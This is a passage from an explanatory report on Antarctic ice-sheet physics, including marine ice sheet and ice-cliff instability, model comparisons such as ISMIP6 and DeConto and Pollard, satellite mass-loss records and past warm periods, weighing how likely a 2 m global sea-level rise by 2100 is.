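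Buttressing can stop the retreat even on a bed that deepens inland. With the same standard values, the exponent on θ is 2.25, so a shelf would have to reduce the stretching stress by 18 percent to cancel the 57 percent increase in the example (0.82^2.25 × 1.57 ≈ 1). A shelf that regrows in a narrow bay or runs aground on a shoal could do this. For this reason, DeConto and colleagues call grounding lines on such beds "conditionally unstable". Retreat also ends where the bed starts to rise again.

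Land rebounds when it loses the weight of ice, which makes the water at the grounding line shallower and might also slow the retreat. DeConto and colleagues tested this by assuming that the rock under all of West Antarctica flows as easily as the lowest estimates of its viscosity imply. This assumption made little difference to the retreat over the next two centuries.

Satellites have recorded fast retreat at three smaller Amundsen Sea glaciers, Pope, Smith and Kohler, whose beds deepen inland. *Monitoring the Multiple Stages of Climate Tipping Systems from Space* presents them as a strong case study for the instability. It is hard to prove from such a record that a retreat would continue by itself, because the warm water is still there. But the physics is well accepted, and ice-sheet models that track the grounding line produce the instability with no extra mechanism added.

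### Marine ice cliff instability

The other proposed runaway process is more violent and much more controversial. If an ice shelf disappears quickly, the glacier behind it may end in a cliff. Above some height, the cliff can't bear its own weight and collapses. If the ice behind it is thicker, the new cliff is taller, and the collapse may continue inland.

The thickness of the ice determines the height of the cliff. Ice has a density of about 917 kg per cubic metre and seawater about 1,028, so ice that is just afloat has 11 percent of its thickness above the water (1 − 917/1028). Ice 900 m thick therefore forms a cliff almost 100 m tall. At the waterline of a 100 m cliff, the ice above exerts a pressure of about 0.9 megapascals, and only air pushes back from the seaward side. DeConto and Pollard assumed the ice had a strength of about 1 megapascal and calculated that a cliff with no ice shelf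 to support it and no water in its crevasses could stand no taller than 100 m.

How tall an ice cliff can stand before it fails depends on how damaged the ice is. DeConto and colleagues collect estimates of more than 500 m for flawless ice exposed slowly, about 200 m for natural ice, and 100 m or less where crevasses run deep. In one fracture calculation, cracking starts at heights as low as 60 m.

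Observations are consistent with a limit on ice-cliff height near 100 m. In *Empirical constraints on ice-cliff calving*, Needell, Walker and Bassis (2025) used lasers on satellites and aircraft to measure 15,015 cliff heights around Greenland and Antarctica. In Antarctica, 95 percent of the cliffs were below 52 m, and the tallest on either ice sheet was 128 m.

It is harder to say how fast a tall cliff would retreat. The calving rate, the speed at which a front sheds ice, is not the same as the speed at which it moves back, because the glacier keeps pushing ice forward:

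retreat rate = calving rate − ice speed

Jakobshavn, a fast glacier in Greenland with a cliff of about 100 m, lost ice from its front at 13 km a year between 2002 and 2015. The glacier flowed forward at about 12 km a year, so its front retreated only about 1 km a year. DeConto and Pollard assumed that cliffs start to fail at a height of 80 m and reach their maximum rate of failure at 100 m. Their default maximum was 3 km a year, and they also ran the model with 0, 1 and 5 km a year. In 2021 DeConto and colleagues allowed up to 13 km a year, based on Jakobshavn.

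Jakobshavn lies in a fjord about 10 km wide, where the walls and a jam of icebergs and sea ice, called mélange, help support the glacier's front. Thwaites is about 120 km wide and faces open sea. DeConto and colleagues argue that wide Antarctic fronts with thicker ice might therefore calve faster than any in Greenland. This is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation, because nobody has observed a cliff of this kind.

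The collapse could stop if the front retreats into shallower water, if mélange supports it, or if the ice flows and thins so quickly that the next cliff is no taller than the last. Most of the recent dispute is about this thinning.

### Models without cliff failure

The IPCC's medium-confidence range for Antarctica relies partly on the ISMIP6 model comparison. *ISMIP6 Antarctica* (Seroussi et al., 2020) reported results from 13 groups. Under RCP8.5, the ice sheet's response to warming between 2015 and 2100 ranged from lowering sea level by 7.8 cm to raising it by 30 cm. These figures exclude the ice that Antarctica would keep losing in an unchanged climate. At the low end, extra snowfall outweighed extra ice discharge.

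Some of the groups also simulated hydrofracture by removing ice shelves on which large amounts of meltwater had collected. This added only 2.8 cm to the sea-level rise. The models left out cliff failure, and the shelves were lost too late in the century for the glaciers behind them to respond fully.

A much simpler model gave a similar result. Ruckert, Shaffer and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms in a Simple Antarctic Ice Sheet*, treated Antarctica as a single body of ice that can undergo marine ice sheet instability but not cliff failure. They fitted the model to ice volumes since the last warm period between ice ages and to recent measurements. It projects, with 90 percent probability, that Antarctica will add 0 to 30 cm to sea level by 2100.

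Models that agree can still share an omission, and Poinelli and colleagues have identified one at Thwaites. Most models assume no melting on the landward side of the grounding line. Satellite radar shows that the tides lift the glacier slightly and let seawater run several kilometres beneath ice that is grounded in most models. Poinelli and colleagues therefore gave their model a grounding zone, in which melting decreases steadily from its full rate at the grounding line to zero at a chosen distance inland.

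They ran 105 simulations of 1996–2023 with different melt rates and with zones up to 6 km long, and compared the results with satellite records of the glacier's speed, thickness and grounding line. Versions with a zone of a few kilometres were four times as likely to reproduce the record as versions without one. (The press release from UC Irvine (2026) instead describes the reconstructed change as "four times more pronounced", which is a different claim.)

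The researchers then ran the model to 2100 with no further warming. Thwaites currently rests against an undersea ridge. With a zone of 4 to 6 km, it had about a 60 percent chance of retreating past this ridge by 2100, and it did so as early as 2038 in some simulations. Behind the ridge, the bed mostly deepens until the next ridge.

The sea-level contribution depends heavily on the length of the zone:

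| Grounding zone | Thwaites's contribution by 2100, mm |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 ± 3.0 |
| 1 km | 14.3 ± 3.1 |
| 3 km | 19.4 ± 5.2 |
| 5 km | 30.1 ± 5.7 |
| Average of ISMIP6 models, constant climate | 15.2 ± 21.8 |

The widely reported doubling to 30 mm comes from the 5 km zone, which matches satellite observations of the 2020s. A zone of about 3 km best fits the whole record since 1996 and gives 19 mm, or 28 percent more than the ISMIP6 average. The zone may well be growing, so 5 km could be the better guide to the future. The model also keeps the ice front fixed and doesn't reduce friction where seawater gets under the ice, and both simplifications could make the estimate too low. Warming the ocean by a further 0.5 to 0.7 °C raised the loss by only about 15 percent.

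Even so, 30 mm is about 2 percent of what Antarctica would have to add for sea level to rise 2 m. Losing all the ice in Thwaites would raise the sea by 65 cm, less than half of the amount needed from Antarctica. The finding matters more to the chance of a 2 m rise if similar intrusions are speeding up many other glaciers, or if the retreat of Thwaites draws ice from the rest of West Antarctica. At the speeds in this model, neither is likely to add a metre by 2100.

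A new round of the model comparison is under way. An Australian-led team has submitted Antarctic simulations designed to show how different ways of modelling melting under ice shelves change the projections for the whole continent. Xinhua's *Australian-led team submits Antarctic ice-sheet projections for global sea-level estimates* (2026) reports that the full results should appear in 2027, before the IPCC's next assessment.

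### Simulations with collapsing cliffs

Projections of more than a metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica alone first became prominent in 2016, when DeConto and Pollard added hydrofracture and cliff failure to a model of the whole ice sheet. They varied three uncertain settings: how strongly warm water melts the ice shelves, how far meltwater deepens crevasses, and how fast cliffs can collapse. Four values of each gave 64 versions of the model. They kept only the versions that reproduced estimates of sea level in two past warm periods and ran those forward under three emissions pathways.

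Under RCP8.5, with the model's default settings, Antarctica at first gains a little ice from heavier snowfall. Hydrofracture then spreads around the middle of the century. The Larsen C shelf disappears in about 2055, and the glaciers of the Amundsen Sea begin a major retreat at around the same time. Antarctica adds 77 cm to sea level by 2100. The large Ross and Weddell Sea shelves disappear later, ice then drains from West Antarctica on three sides, and the entire West Antarctic ice sheet collapses within 250 years.

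The result for 2100 depended strongly on how high sea level was about three million years ago, which geologists know only roughly. If Antarctica contributed 10 to 20 m then, 15 of the 64 versions passed the test, and they averaged 105 cm of sea-level rise by 2100 under RCP8.5, with a standard deviation of 30 cm. If it contributed 5 to 15 m, 29 versions passed, and they averaged 64 cm, with a standard deviation of 49 cm. Correcting for an ocean that was too cold off West Antarctica raised the 105 cm average to 114 cm. Under RCP2.6 the averages were 16 cm or less.

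DeConto and Pollard warned that their rates of ice loss "should not be viewed as actual predictions". Their model divided Antarctica into squares 10 km across, which is coarse for the front of a glacier, and it left out the effect of fresh water from melting ice on the ocean.

Five years later, a heavily revised version of the same model gave far lower estimates for this century. DeConto and colleagues ran 196 versions for each scenario and kept the 109 that matched both recent ice loss and the two warm periods. The table gives Antarctica's contribution in centimetres, with the 17th to 83rd percentiles in brackets.

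| Scenario | 2100 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 8 (6–10) | 103 (61–122) |
| 2 °C | 9 (7–11) | 109 (68–125) |
| 3 °C | 15 (8–27) | 154 (104–203) |
| RCP8.5 | 34 (20–53) | 957 (687–1,355) |

The median for RCP8.5 in 2100 fell to between a third and a half of the 2016 averages, although the new model let cliffs collapse at up to 13 km a year instead of 5. DeConto and colleagues attribute the drop to better physics, a new calibration, and a revised simulation of the atmosphere in which widespread surface melting starts about 25 years later. Lowering the maximum collapse rate from 13 to 8 km a year had little effect on the medians. In this model, when the shelves break up seems to matter more for 2100 than how fast the cliffs then collapse.

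When DeConto and colleagues included the fresh water from melting ice in their simulations, the collapse came even later. The water spread over the ocean around Antarctica and allowed more sea ice to form, which reduced the warming of the air by more than 5 °C. It also trapped heat below the surface, which melted the ice shelves from beneath. The cooler air had the larger effect, so the retreat slowed.

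The 3 °C scenario is the closest to the warming expected under current policies. In about a tenth of its simulations, a major retreat of West Antarctic ice began abruptly in the second half of the century. The 90th percentile of Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2100 was 33 cm. In a single simulation with average settings, Antarctica added 21 cm by 2100 under this scenario. It added 8 cm if large-scale removal of carbon dioxide began in 2060, and 17 cm if removal began in 2070.

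*Climate model differences contribute deep uncertainty in future Antarctic ice loss* also used an ice-sheet model that includes cliff failure. Driven by output from the latest climate models, it projected noticeably more ice loss than either ISMIP6 or the IPCC. This is not independent evidence for cliff collapse, because the model already included that mechanism.

### Whether Thwaites would run away

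In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism directly by removing the ice shelf from realistic simulations of Thwaites to see how the cliff would respond. They used three ice-sheet models, at resolutions of 1 to 1.5 km near the front.

They replaced DeConto and Pollard's rule for cliff failure with one from Crawford, Benn and colleagues (2021), in *Marine ice-cliff instability modeling shows mixed-mode ice-cliff failure*. Crawford and colleagues had simulated how a cliff slowly deforms and then fractures, representing the ice as particles that can break apart. Under their rule, cliffs stand until they are 135 m tall, which corresponds to ice more than 1,200 m thick. The calving rate then starts at about 1 m a day and rises steeply with height, with no upper limit.

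In the first experiment, Morlighem and colleagues removed all the floating ice at once and ran the models for 100 years. They used the fastest calving rates that the rule allows, left out mélange, and prevented the shelf and the front from growing back. The front of Thwaites stayed close to where it started in all three models.

Part of the reason is that the glacier now ends on a rise in the bed only about 500 m below sea level, so the cliff was taller than 135 m in just a few places. Calving there reached at most 6 to 7 m a day, or about 2.5 km a year. Losing the shelf roughly doubled the speed of the ice, adding as much as 3 km a year, so ice mostly arrived at the front faster than calving removed it. The faster flow also stretched the ice near the front and thinned it by more than 100 m a year, which lowered the cliff.

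The second experiment tested whether Thwaites, even if safe today, might become vulnerable after retreating into the deep basin behind it. It first forced the grounding line back by 1 km a year for 50 years, to where the bed is more than 1,000 m below sea level, and then removed the ice shelf. This left a cliff taller than 135 m over large areas, but it retreated only slightly for a couple of years and then stopped. By the time the grounding line reached the basin, the ice there was much thinner than it is today, and it thinned further once the shelf was gone.

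Bassis and colleagues (2021), in *Transition to marine ice cliff instability controlled by ice thickness gradients and velocity*, had already found that thinning can stabilise a retreating cliff. Retreat exposes taller cliffs only if the ice thickens inland quickly enough to outpace the thinning caused by faster flow. Cliff height, which determines the calving rate in both rules, is therefore not enough on its own to predict runaway retreat.

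Morlighem and colleagues found that calving would have to be 25 times faster to set off an unstoppable retreat. This margin is less reassuring than it sounds because the rule gives a calving rate of zero for cliffs below 135 m, so multiplying the rate by 25 doesn't test what would happen if cliffs began to fail at 100 m. The study combined worst-case assumptions about the shelf with a rule that Crawford and colleagues themselves describe as conservative. Their simulation lets the ice deform first and break afterwards, but in a real cliff both happen together, which probably makes the cliff fail earlier and faster. The models also left out ordinary calving, such as the release of large flat icebergs.

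Measurements published since then suggest that the rule underestimates how fast cliffs calve. Needell and colleagues found 16 glaciers with cliffs above 90 m and calculated calving rates during retreat at four of them. Cliffs of about 100 m shed ice at more than three times the rate in DeConto and Pollard's rule, a multiple that implies more than 9 km a year. Crawford and colleagues' rule would produce the observed rates only if the cliffs were nearly twice as tall. Fast cliff calving also began without the collapse of a large ice shelf.

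In Morlighem and colleagues' models, Thwaites flows at no more than about 6 km a year after it loses its ice shelf. Calving at 9 km a year would be faster than that, so the front would start to retreat if 100 m cliffs on Thwaites behaved like the cliffs of those four glaciers.

Calving from ice cliffs may not continue once it starts. None of the four glaciers that Needell and colleagues studied went into runaway retreat. Their calving slowed or stopped once the cliffs had thinned and the front had reached ice that thickened only gently inland. The thinning that prevented runaway retreat at Thwaites in the simulations therefore also occurs on real glaciers. But four is a small sample, and cliffs elsewhere could form in front of ice that thickens more steeply.

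The evidence now suggests that ice cliffs can calve quickly, but that Thwaites will not undergo runaway retreat this century. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the continent, because Morlighem and colleagues simulated only the Amundsen Sea coast, in a constant climate. In DeConto and Pollard's model, the largest losses come after extreme warming has also removed the ice shelves in the Ross and Weddell Seas and ice has begun to retreat into deep basins in East Antarctica. Morlighem and colleagues also point out that their result does not mean West Antarctica is stable, because marine ice sheet instability could still cause rapid sea-level rise over several centuries.

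### Which simulations reach 2 metres

The next table compares projections of Antarctica's contribution by 2100 under RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 with the amount needed for a global rise of 2 m.

| Simulations | Cliff failure | Contribution by 2100, cm | Type of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISMIP6, beyond the loss in a constant climate | No | −8 to 30 | All results |
| Ruckert and colleagues | No | 0 to 30 | 90 percent |
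| IPCC, medium confidence | No | 12 (3–34) | Likely |
| DeConto and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | 34 (20–53) | 17th–83rd percentiles |
| DeConto and Pollard, 2016, lower past sea level | Yes | 64 ± 49 | Standard deviation |
| DeConto and Pollard, 2016, higher past sea level | Yes | 105 ± 30 | Standard deviation |
| The same with a warmer ocean | Yes | 114 ± 36 | Standard deviation |
| Needed for a global rise of 2 m | | about 136 | |

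Only the 2016 simulations come near the required amount. *Evolving understanding of Antarctic ice-sheet physics and ambiguity in probabilistic sea-level projections* (Kopp, DeConto and colleagues, 2017) combined the 29 versions that had passed the looser test with projections for the other components of sea-level rise, so its results show what would have to happen for the global total to pass 2 m.

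Under RCP8.5, the median total in 2100 was 1.46 m and the 83rd percentile was 2.09 m, so more than a sixth of the combinations exceeded 2 m. The high results came from versions that let cliffs collapse at 5 km a year and let meltwater break up the ice shelves (hydrofracture). With the fastest cliff collapse, the median total was 2.13 m. Without either cliff failure or hydrofracture, it was about 1.25 m. Even the 99.9th percentile was only 1.97 m under RCP4.5 and 1.22 m under RCP2.6.

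These percentages depend on which values DeConto and Pollard chose to test, so they are not probabilities. They picked a few values for each setting to see how the model would respond, without judging how likely each one was. If they had tested a top speed of 4 km a year, or 8, the share of simulations above 2 m would have been different. Kopp and colleagues therefore call the results "simulation frequency distributions" and advise against using them alone as a best estimate. The simulations do show that a model that obeys the laws of ice flow can produce a rise of more than 2 m by 2100, given very high emissions, early loss of the shelves and fast cliff collapse.

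The 2021 revision removes much of the support for the early loss of ice shelves. Adding its 83rd percentile for Antarctica, 53 cm, to the IPCC's medians for the other components gives a global rise of about 1.2 m by 2100. In the same simulations, however, Antarctica's median contribution reaches 1 m by 2125, and by 2150 it is growing by more than 6 cm a year. If the other components add about 20 cm more between 2100 and 2125, the global total would pass 2 m in about 2130. If surface melting began a few decades earlier, this model would therefore exceed 2 m before the end of the century.

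Under very high emissions, projections of how much Antarctica will add to sea level by 2300 differ by metres. A study by Coulon, Klose and colleagues, summarised in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Antarctica's future beyond 2100* (2025), projects 0.7 to 6.0 m and describes the eventual collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet on that path as "virtually certain". An older study by DeConto and colleagues gives a range under RCP8.5 that starts higher, at 6.9 m. For low emissions, the older study's range of 0.7 to 1.4 m under RCP2.6 falls within the newer study's range of −0.1 to 1.7 m.

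## What satellite records and past warm periods can rule in or out

In the simulations that reach 2 m by 2100, Antarctica loses ice far faster than satellites have ever recorded. Measurements can show whether such an acceleration has begun, and geological evidence can show whether ice sheets have ever shrunk that quickly.

### The measured rate and the rate that 2 metres needs

Global sea level now rises by about 4.7 mm a year, more than twice the rate of the early twentieth century. Satellites have measured the height of the sea surface since 1993 by timing radar pulses that bounce off it. Hamlington and colleagues used that record to calculate that the rate grew from about 2.1 mm a year in 1993 to about 4.5 mm a year in 2023, an average increase of 0.08 mm a year every year (*The rate of global sea level rise doubled during the past three decades*, 2024).

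The sea is already about 10 cm higher than in 2000. To be 2 m higher by 2100, it has to rise another 1.9 m in 74 years:

1,900 mm ÷ 74 years ≈ 26 mm a year

This is about five and a half times the present rate. The rate can't jump to 26 mm a year overnight, so it would have to go well above that later. If it grew steadily from 4.7 mm a year, the acceleration a would have to satisfy

4.7 × 74 + ½ × a × 74² = 1,900

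which gives 0.57 mm a year every year, seven times the measured acceleration. By 2100 the sea would be rising by 47 mm a year.

If the measured acceleration stays constant, the sea will be about 0.67 m higher in 2100 than in 2000, which is between the IPCC's medians for the intermediate and high pathways (SSP2-4.5 and SSP3-7.0). But thirty years of data cannot show that the acceleration will stay constant. The rate of rise has roughly doubled in those thirty years, and if it keeps doubling at that pace, the rise from 2000 to 2100 will be about 1.0 m. Within the satellite record, the rates implied by constant acceleration and by thirty-year doubling differ by at most about 0.2 mm a year, which is hard to detect when an El Niño can shift global sea level by several millimetres. If the rate doubled every 18 years, the rise would pass 2 m by 2100.

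### What the ice sheets are losing now

The longest record of ice loss comes from IMBIE, an international project that reconciles satellite measurements of the ice sheets. ESA's *Faster-flowing glaciers fuel decades of polar ice loss* (2026) summarises its latest results, which draw on 42 surveys and 27 satellite missions. Different satellites measure the height of the ice, its gravity and how fast glaciers move. Greenland and Antarctica together lost 11.3 trillion tonnes of ice between 1979 and 2023, which raised sea level by 3.14 cm.

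Velicogna used only satellite gravity measurements, covering 2002–2025, in *Antarctica Ice Mass Loss Since 2002 From Satellite Time Variable Gravity Missions*. The table compares both records with the latest figure for the world's other glaciers, from *Global glacier mass change in 2025* (2026).

| Ice | Period | Loss, gigatonnes a year | Sea-level rise, mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland, IMBIE | 1980s | 60 | 0.17 |
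| Greenland, IMBIE | 2010s | 264 | 0.73 |
| Greenland, gravity | 2002–2025 | 251 ± 47 | 0.69 |
| Antarctica, IMBIE | 1980s | 48 | 0.13 |
| Antarctica, IMBIE | 2010s | 202 | 0.56 |
| Antarctica, gravity | 2002–2025 | 101 ± 89 | 0.28 |
| Other glaciers | 2025 | 408 ± 132 | 1.1 |

On these figures, the other glaciers currently add about as much water as both ice sheets together, although they hold less than 1 percent as much ice.

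The Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets both lost more than four times as much ice a year in the 2010s as in the 1980s, but Velicogna finds negligible acceleration in the loss since 2002. In Greenland, a run of colder summers has reduced melting since 2012, though the ice sheet still lost more than it gained in the year to 2026, for the thirtieth year running, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2026). In Antarctica, snowfall offset the losses. The continent gained about 695 gigatonnes between July 2021 and April 2023, enough to lower sea level by 1.9 mm, according to Xinhua's *Multiyear tropical warm pool warming temporarily slows Antarctic mass loss, study finds* (2026). Persistent warmth in the tropical ocean had changed the winds and steered moist air towards East Antarctica. Such warm spells come about once a decade, so the gain will probably not last.

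Heavy snowfall can mask glacier losses in Antarctica's total ice balance. The Amundsen Sea coast lost 124 ± 7 gigatonnes of ice a year throughout the gravity record, more than the net loss of the whole continent. IMBIE finds that West Antarctica's discharge has increased in every decade since measurements began. Since a 2 m rise would depend on discharge, the recent pause in net ice loss does little to rule it out.

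IMBIE attributes 84 percent of the combined ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica since 1979 to faster glacier discharge and 16 percent to surface melting. If discharge caused all of Antarctica's net loss, it must have caused about 70 percent of Greenland's over the whole period, even though surface melting dominated there around 2010.

If Antarctica's ice loss kept quadrupling every thirty years from its 2010s level, it would add about 60 cm to sea level by 2100. That is less than half of the 1.36 m needed to reach 2 m under very high emissions.

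### How earlier projections have fared

The IPCC's 2013 projections start in 2007, so Slangen and colleagues could compare them with measurements up to 2018. The total rise was close to the centre of its projected range, as were the contributions from thermal expansion, Greenland and Antarctica. Glaciers added less than the central projection, while changes in water stored on land added more, at a rate at the top of the likely range. These two errors partly cancelled in the total.

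Climate models also reproduce recent sea-level rise better than earlier rise. They account for only 51 percent of the observed rise between 1901 and 1990, but 91 percent for 1971–2015 and 99 percent for 2006–2015.

Ice-sheet models have a weaker record. Bamber and colleagues recall that in the 1990s satellites showed glaciers in Greenland and on the Amundsen Sea coast changing much faster than models of the time could reproduce. They also cite a 2021 comparison by Aschwanden and others in which few current models matched observations. The models disagreed even about whether the Antarctic ice sheet had recently been raising or lowering sea level.

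The match between observed and projected global sea-level rise is only a weak test of the Antarctic projections, because Antarctica added less than half a millimetre a year from 2007 to 2018.

### Whether today's ice loss predicts the next decades

In *Emergent decadal predictability in Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise*, McCormack, Morlighem and colleagues (2026) examined how far ahead the present rate of Antarctic ice loss can predict later rates. They compared the rate in 2025 with the rate in later decades across all the ice-sheet models behind the IPCC's 2021 projections, including those behind its low-likelihood, high-impact scenarios. Models that simulate rapid ice loss in 2025 also simulate rapid loss for the next several decades, regardless of emissions pathway or model complexity.

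This is because Antarctica's ice is so thick that it takes decades to respond to a change in climate, so most of the loss before the middle of the century is a response to warming that has already happened. *Antarctic Ice Sheet Monitoring Informs Better Near-Term Sea-Level Rise Adaptation Plans* (Klein, Imdieke and Pearson, 2026) summarises the relationship as holding well until about 2055. It then weakens and disappears by roughly 2080, according to *Antarctica offers 30 years of predictability in sea-level rise* (2026) by SAEF, the Antarctic research programme that McCormack works for. By then, feedbacks such as retreat over deepening beds control the loss in some simulations.

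McCormack and colleagues think this rules out the IPCC's high-impact projections for the next three decades. In those projections, the sea rises by 7 mm a year in 2025 and 13 mm a year in 2055, adding about 30 cm over the period. The projected rate for 2025 is about 50 percent higher than the measured rate of 4.7 mm a year, which seems good evidence against this particular path.

The relationship is weaker evidence about the real ice sheet because it is a correlation among models, and a process that all of them omit could break it in reality without affecting the correlation. It also helps only if a model reproduces today's loss, a condition that McCormack stresses in Monash University's *Antarctica is giving us a warning of sea level rise*. The measured rate of loss depends on the period chosen. The figure for the 2010s is twice the average for 2002–2025, and in 2022 the continent was gaining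 mass. A forecaster would do better to use discharge, or an average long enough to smooth out variations in snowfall.

Mosbeux, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *On the predictability of Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise*, reach a more restricted conclusion. They ran six ice-sheet models and compared the results with the losses observed since the early 1990s. Over most of Antarctica, the models agreed poorly with the observations, and present loss did not predict loss to 2100. The only exception was the Amundsen Sea coast, where present loss predicted loss to the end of the century and beyond. The two studies may be compatible, because the Amundsen Sea glaciers dominate the continent's loss today. The current total would not show whether other regions will begin to contribute later.

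If McCormack and colleagues are right that the rate at which Antarctica adds to sea level will no more than double by 2055, Antarctica will have added only 3 or 4 cm by then, counted from the IPCC's baseline. To reach the 1.36 m needed for a global rise of 2 m by 2100, it would have to add an average of nearly 30 mm a year for the remaining 45 years. Predictability until mid-century therefore makes a 2 m rise by 2100 less likely, but it doesn't rule out a sudden acceleration later.

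### Simulations that match the satellite data

A study by Lin and colleagues used the satellite record to filter projections for the whole century. Existing simulations tend to reflect the modelling choices that most groups favour, whether or not those choices fit the observations. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning emulator on simulations from the ISMIP6 model comparison, which let them vary more than twenty assumptions and generate hundreds of thousands of projections. They then kept only the projections that agreed with satellite measurements since 2002.

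The preprint *Bias-corrected Antarctic sea-level projections reveal greater impact of historical warming* projects that, under very high emissions, Antarctica will add a median of 15.7 cm to sea level by 2100, and 25.4 cm at the 95th percentile. El Diario del Fin del Mundo's *Antártida perderá hielo incluso con menos emisiones* (2026) gives the same figures for the version published in *Nature Geoscience*. The higher figure is not a maximum, though reports often describe it as the most that Antarctica could add.

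For comparison, the IPCC's medium-confidence projections for very high emissions have a median of 12 cm and a 95th percentile of 57 cm. The satellite data raised the central estimate slightly and cut the upper end by more than half. Adding 25.4 cm to the IPCC's medians for the other components gives a global sea-level rise of about 0.9 m.

The direction of change is more certain in the study, which finds a probability of at least 92 percent that Antarctica will lose mass over the century even if emissions fall steeply. Environmental News Network's *How Cutting Emissions May Limit Antarctic Ice Loss and Protect Coastlines* reports a probability of at least 89 percent that Antarctica will lose less mass under the most ambitious low-emissions pathway than under very high emissions. Three assumptions contributed most to the uncertainty: how the ice shelves respond to a warmer ocean, how easily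 the ice slides over its bed, and how fast the air and ocean around Antarctica warm.

Lin (2026), in *Committed Antarctic Ice Sheet mass loss*, acknowledges that the emulator could not learn how ice cracks, how lakes and rivers beneath the ice sheet change, or how the ice, ocean, air and solid Earth affect one another, because the underlying simulations omit these processes. Lin also describes the way the models break up ice shelves as a modelling choice rather than well-understood physics.

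These omissions could bias the result in either direction. *Subglacial water amplifies Antarctic contributions to sea-level rise* reports that leaving out water at the base of the ice can make projections too low and put the start of rapid retreat too late. *Bedrock uplift reduces Antarctic sea-level contribution over next centuries* (2025) concludes that omitting the rebound of the land makes projections too high.

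Fitting a model to satellite records can partly make up for a process the model leaves out, but only if that process has already started. If water under the ice is speeding up glaciers today, the satellites have recorded its effect. Modellers who leave the water out can still match the measurements by, say, making the bed more slippery, and the projection then includes some of the ice loss it would otherwise miss. The largest ice shelves have not broken up since 2002, so data from those years cannot test how fast the glaciers behind them would collapse.

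The simulations by DeConto and colleagues, which include hydrofracture and cliff failure, also matched recent ice loss, but their median of 34 cm for very high emissions is above Lin and colleagues' 95th percentile. Two sets of simulations can therefore match satellite records and still disagree about 2100. The 25 cm figure is a good estimate of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise if nothing new happens there, but a poor guide to the chance of 2 m.

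### What past warm periods show

Geologists can look for rapid ice loss over a much longer period than satellite records cover. In the last interglacial, a warm period between about 129,000 and 116,000 years ago, sea level was 5 to 10 m higher than now. Bamber and colleagues put the average sea-surface temperature then at only 0.2 °C above the pre-industrial level, with a peak of about 0.9 °C above it, and the world is already warmer than that.

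Antarctica may have supplied 3 to 6 m of the extra sea-level height during that warm period, which would mean that much of the West Antarctic ice sheet disappeared. This is strong evidence that modest warming can eventually remove a great deal of ice. The comparison with today is flawed, though, because changes in the Earth's orbit gave the polar regions more summer sunshine then, and warming near the ice may have been much greater than the small global average.

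The high sea level of the last interglacial is also weak evidence about how fast the sea rose. A rise of 10 m over 5,000 years would average only 2 mm a year, less than half of today's rate. Old shorelines and fossil corals show how high the sea stood much better than they show the century in which it rose. The last interglacial therefore supports a rise of several metres over the coming millennia, but it fits a fast start as well as a slow one.

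During Meltwater Pulse 1A, which began about 14,600 years ago at the end of the last ice age, the sea rose by 8 to 15 m within a few centuries, at 2 to 4 cm a year. A 2 m rise by 2100 would now require 2.6 cm a year, which is within that range. Bamber and colleagues conclude that one or more ice sheets must have become unstable during the pulse, and that ice sheets can raise the sea by around 4 m in a century.

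At that time, ice still covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the sea was around 100 m lower than now. The ice reached latitudes where summers are warm enough to melt the surface over huge areas, whereas most of Antarctica is too cold for that. Nobody is sure which ice sheets the water came from or what set off the collapse.

The world also had more ice to lose then, equivalent to about 165 m of sea level, compared with about 65 m in today's ice sheets. If the possible rate of loss were proportional to the amount of ice, 20 to 40 mm a year then would correspond to about 8 to 16 mm a year now, which is less than the required rate. This scaling is crude, because a small ice sheet on a deep bed might well collapse faster, relative to its size, than a large one on dry land. Even so, the difference in ice volume makes the period a less direct precedent than it appears from the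 matching rates alone.

Physical limits on glaciers lead to a lower estimate. A 2008 study by Pfeffer and others, described by Bamber and colleagues, estimated the most extreme plausible response of the ice sheets. It concluded that a rise of more than 2 m by 2100 was implausible, with at most 62 cm from Antarctica, but it gave no probability for either figure. Bamber and colleagues suspect that 62 cm is too low to represent an Antarctic contribution with less than a 1 percent chance, because the revised simulations with cliff failure have a 95th percentile of about 60 cm.

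### Whether past high seas require collapsing cliffs

Something other than collapsing ice cliffs could explain past sea levels, which makes those levels weaker evidence about this century. DeConto and Pollard proposed cliff collapse partly because their model otherwise lost too little ice in past warm periods. Edwards and colleagues (2019) tested this argument in *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability*.

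"Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability" (Edwards et al., 2019) uses an emulator fitted to DeConto and Pollard's 2016 simulations to estimate results for settings that the original study had not tried. It compares versions with and without cliff failure against estimates of Antarctic ice loss in three periods: the warm climate of about three million years ago, the last interglacial, and 1992–2017.

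Versions without cliff failure could reproduce all three, and their 95th percentile for Antarctica's contribution by 2100 was below 43 cm in every emissions scenario. With cliff failure included, the most likely contribution under very high emissions was 45 cm, well below the averages of 64 to 114 cm in the 2016 study.

This removes one argument for cliff collapse but isn't evidence against it. The estimates of past ice loss are so uncertain that versions of the model with very different projections all fit them. Better estimates could change that. If geologists showed that Antarctica lost enough ice three million years ago to raise the sea by 15 or 20 m, models without cliff collapse would have more trouble matching the loss. There would be less need for cliff collapse to explain a loss nearer 5 m.

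### What a quiet record implies about a 1-in-20 outcome

Suppose that a collapse large enough for a 2 m rise has a 5 percent chance of starting between now and 2100, and that the chance is the same every year. The yearly chance h then satisfies

(1 − h)^74 = 0.95

so h is about 0.07 percent. The probability of seeing no collapse in the 45 years of Antarctic satellite data is (1 − h)^45, or 97 percent. If a collapse were impossible, the probability would be 100 percent. A quiet record is almost as likely in either case, so it can hardly change anyone's estimate. To make 45 quiet years surprising, with a probability below 5 percent, the yearly chance would have to be more than 6 percent, and a collapse before 2100 would then be almost certain. The satellite record can rule out that kind of instability but not a rare one. In reality the chance probably grows with warming, so the cooler years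 already measured reveal even less.

Unlike the satellite record, the geological record includes rapid ice-sheet collapses, but they happened under different conditions. Meltwater Pulse 1A lasted about 400 of the roughly 10,000 years in which the ice-age ice sheets melted. That share, about 4 percent, is close to the experts' 5 percent, but it can't be used as a probability for this century without judging how much Antarctica resembles the ice sheets that are gone.

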